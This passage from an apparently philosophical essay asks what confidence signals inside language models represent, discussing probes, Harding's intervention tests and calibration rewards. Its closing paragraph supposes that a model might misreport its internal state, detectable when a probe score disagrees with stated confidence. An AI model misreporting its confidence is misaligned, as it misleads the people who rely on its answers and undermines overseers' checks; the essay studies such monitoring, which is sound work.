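The absolute figures imply that a probe on Gemma's own activity had an AUROC of about 0.75 on a full set of trivia questions, but only about 0.53, close to chance, on those where the models disagreed. So most of what the probe detected was information that other models shared. Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns, and found that familiarity with these concepts accounted for much of the probes' success on factual questions.

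The comparison on disagreements may exaggerate the advantage of self-prediction. Exactly one model is right on each of these questions, so any sign of the other model's success pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction. The advantage would still be evidence that each network carries some information specific to itself, but not that a model's own activity adds much to a prediction.

On a correlation-based theory, these results make question difficulty a serious alternative to the reliability of the model's own state as what the signal represents. How the signal is used could distinguish the two. Suppose a model declined to answer whenever the signal was low. Difficulty would explain why declining helped only if we added that this model tends to be wrong about hard questions. The signal could then be about the model's chance of being right, even if another model's activity predicted that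 chance equally well. This argument applies only if something uses the signal.

### Information that nothing uses

As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, informational theories explain why probes would matter to the study of representation. If representing something means carrying information about it, a successful probe is direct evidence of a representation. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the same probe shows only that a signal is available. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction about its own probes, calling it "a separate question" whether the model uses the direction they find. Shea likewise contrasts his notion of representation with a thin one that means only "decodable".

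A tree's rings carry information about its age, which a forester can read, but nothing in the tree responds to the number of rings. On consumer-based theories, the rings therefore have no content for the tree. By the same reasoning, activity that predicts correct answers would have no content for a model if it had no effect on what the model does.

The probe's own output can have content because people made the probe for a purpose. If engineers use it to choose which answers to check, a low score can mean that an answer is probably wrong. This content depends on the engineers' plans and on what makes their checks worthwhile. Their use of the probe does not give the activity it reads any content for the model. At most, that activity becomes an early stage in a larger system that includes the network, the probe and the people.

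Engineers can also give a probe an automatic consumer. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe's score to decide when a "student" model should ask a "teacher" model for help with a math problem. Asking is worthwhile if the student would otherwise fail and the teacher can help. If researchers keep the arrangement for that reason, a low score comes to mean that the student will probably fail on its own.

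*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveys how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation, and separates four properties an internal state can have. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, its format may be usable, and the system may actually use it. The retina, for example, carries useful information about which object a person is looking at, but in a format that needs much more processing. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily read format, although texture does not help the rat find food.

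A linear probe for correctness shows that the information is present in the model and in a simple format. The information would plainly be useful for deciding whether to answer, but none of this shows that the model uses it. The Bielik models carried information that a probe could read, yet they almost never declined to answer.

Baker and colleagues do not rank these standards, because each suits a different kind of research. An engineer who wants to build a gate needs only usable information. But a standard based on possible uses does not determine what a confidence signal represents. The same activity would represent correctness to a researcher interested in abstention and difficulty to one who wants to pick questions for an exam.

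### Harding's conditions

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the distinction between information and use into a series of tests. On Harding's account, a pattern of activity h represents a property Z if

1. h carries information about Z,
2. the system uses that information to perform its task, and
3. h could misrepresent Z.

Harding offers these conditions as building blocks that different theories can adapt. The first requires only a probe that predicts Z on new inputs. For the second, researchers alter the activity to remove information about Z, and check whether the system does worse at its task in the way they would expect. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the rest of the network reads the activity, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it. The alteration a must make every plausible probe g for Z less certain:

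H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the probe's prediction is. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. Otherwise the alteration may have damaged the system's performance by removing something else.

In the third test, researchers correct the activity instead of removing information from it. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would alter the activity until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then became more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activity had misrepresented the word.

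We can apply the same test to confidence. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, probes predict that the answer is right, and the model stands by it when asked. Researchers could alter the model's internal activity until the probes predicted a wrong answer, without changing the predictions of probes for difficulty and subject matter. If the model then withdrew the answer, that would be good evidence that the original activity had misrepresented the answer as correct. If the model became equally hesitant about its right answers, the alteration had probably changed something more general.

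Altering a model's activity before it answers may change the answer, and so change whether it is correct, which is what the confidence signal is supposed to match. This problem does not arise for word classes. The test is therefore cleaner once the answer is fixed, as it was when Kumaran and colleagues swapped activity between Gemma's answers. By Harding's standard, that experiment is strong but incomplete evidence that the model uses the signal, because the swapped answers differed in more than confidence and the control with similarly rated answers only partly allows for this.

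Difficulty and correctness may be so closely linked in a network that any alteration that changes information about one also changes information about the other. Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of them the network's activity represents. One remedy is to test inputs for which difficulty doesn't predict correctness. Questions that one of Ashuach and colleagues' models answered correctly and another answered incorrectly are a good place to start, since a question's general difficulty can't explain that difference.

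*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions similar to Harding's first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. This may be reasonable in a test of whether a state represents anything at all. But errors are the most useful cases for finding out what a confidence signal represents, because different signals would be false under each candidate answer.

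### Content without success

Harding follows Shea in linking misrepresentation to failure at a task. In a commentary on Shea's book, Robert Rupert (2021) denies that content depends on success or function. He argues that cognitive science tries to explain why people's behaviour differs from what chance would predict. For example, after reading a page, people write answers that correlate with the text. A parent may regard the result as a success or a failure, but the scientist only needs to explain the correlation. Rupert compares this with meteorology, which explains hurricanes without treating them as bad.

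Many cases psychologists study do not seem to involve success. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to answer "lamp" when asked to name furniture. Some people refuse to eat fudge shaped like faeces, although they know it is fudge. Rupert expects explanations of such behaviour to mention representations, and doubts that a history of successful behaviour could account for all the contents those explanations need.

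In his reply, Shea agrees that cognitive science explains more than success. He argues that Rupert has answered the question of which behaviour the science studies, not which behaviour counts as successful. Delusions fit Shea's account because misrepresentation helps explain why a patient's life goes badly. He explains priming by the physical properties of the representations, not by their contents. Success in his sense need not be good, since a correct representation can help someone commit a murder. He also objects that statistical regularities occur throughout science, so a theory based on them must still explain what is special about representation.

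Rupert too describes representations as structures that help to produce behaviour, directly or indirectly, so information that a probe can decode would not qualify if it has no effect on the model. His view would differ from Shea's for a signal that has effects but no history of success. Suppose low confidence makes a model write "perhaps" more often, although training never rewarded this. On Shea's theory, that effect would give the signal no content, but Rupert could still use content to explain the pattern. He would need some other way to decide whether the signal represents correctness or difficulty, though, and relying on the strength of correlations would bring back the problems of purely informational theories.

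### Rewarding an accurate number

A model that states its confidence in words gives people a signal without a probe. Standard training for reasoning models rewards right answers and gives nothing for wrong ones, so it does not discourage a confident guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a reward for calibration. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

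R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the squared term makes q = p the best number to state, as it does for a confidence head. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is needed because a model rewarded for calibration alone could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Under the combined reward, that strategy earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 0.3 chance of success earns 0.09 on average. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared term, the honest attempt would earn about −0.31 and the absurd answer would be the better choice.

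The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples so the model would often lack information. They compared its stated confidence with several ways of obtaining confidence from a model rewarded only for correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

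| Confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated, correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe on that model | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate model trained to judge its answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Probability of its answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
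| Stated, with calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0 to 62.1 per cent. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the calibrated statements did, and a gate with a suitable threshold could have used them. But they would have badly misled anyone who took them at face value, so the calibrated statements were a much better signal for human readers.

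Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis raised its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the other model to write one reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### What the stated number is about

A model's stated confidence has the same content whether we look at how it was rewarded or how people use it. Training reinforced stating certain numbers because they matched how often the answers were right, and people need that match when they decide whether to rely on an answer or check it. Because the reward depends on the whole scale, "0.7" can mean that the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, not merely that it is safe to use. The reward and the users can still differ over what counts as right, since training on HotpotQA accepted only answers that exactly matched the reference.

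Stated confidence is less likely than the probes to be tracking only the difficulty of the question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence. If two samples answer "Paris" with a confidence of 0.3 each and one answers "Lyon" with 0.8, Paris wins a simple vote, but Lyon wins a weighted vote by 0.8 to 0.6. A number that measured only difficulty would be the same for all three samples and could not change the result. Weighted votes were more accurate than simple ones, so the stated confidence must carry some information about the particular answer.

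The trained signal also seems to remain partly a signal of difficulty. When only one answer can be right, the probabilities of the different answers should not add up to more than 1. The trained model's confidence scores added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but often to more on unfamiliar kinds of question. Scores that add up to more than 1 contain at least one error if each represents how likely its answer is to be right, but they are consistent if each represents only how easy the question is. The reward supports the first reading, because it penalised the model for being confident in wrong answers however easy the question was.

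Whether a model's stated confidence shares its content with an internal signal depends on how the model produces the statement. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that stating confidence may draw on the same internal representations as finding the answer. Their linear probe does not test this, because they applied it to the model trained without the calibration reward. In Gemma, activity after an answer affects the rating the model later states, so such a link is plausible.

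If the calibration reward strengthened such a link, it would have given the internal signal a consumer within the model. On Shea's theory, the signal could then have its own content, which might differ from that of the stated confidence. For example, one internal state might represent that a necessary paragraph is missing and another that a name is familiar, and the model could combine them into a stated probability that the answer is right. The contents would be the same only if a single internal state already represented that probability and the model put it into words.

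The model might also estimate its confidence by rereading its own reasoning, much as Xiao and colleagues' predictor judges the answers of other models. In that case, there may be no earlier confidence signal whose content the stated confidence could share. Harding's interventions could help distinguish these possibilities. If researchers removed information about correctness from the activity just after the answer but left the written reasoning in place, a model that reports an internal signal should state less accurate numbers, while one that rereads its reasoning should be largely unaffected.

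What the internal signal represents matters when a probe's score and the model's stated confidence differ. Suppose the probe's score is low and the model states a confidence of 0.9. If the signal and the statement both represent the probability that the answer is correct, at least one of them is inaccurate, and engineers have reason to suspect that the model is misreporting its internal state. If the signal represents the question's difficulty, both could be accurate, because a model can be right to be confident in its answer to a hard question.
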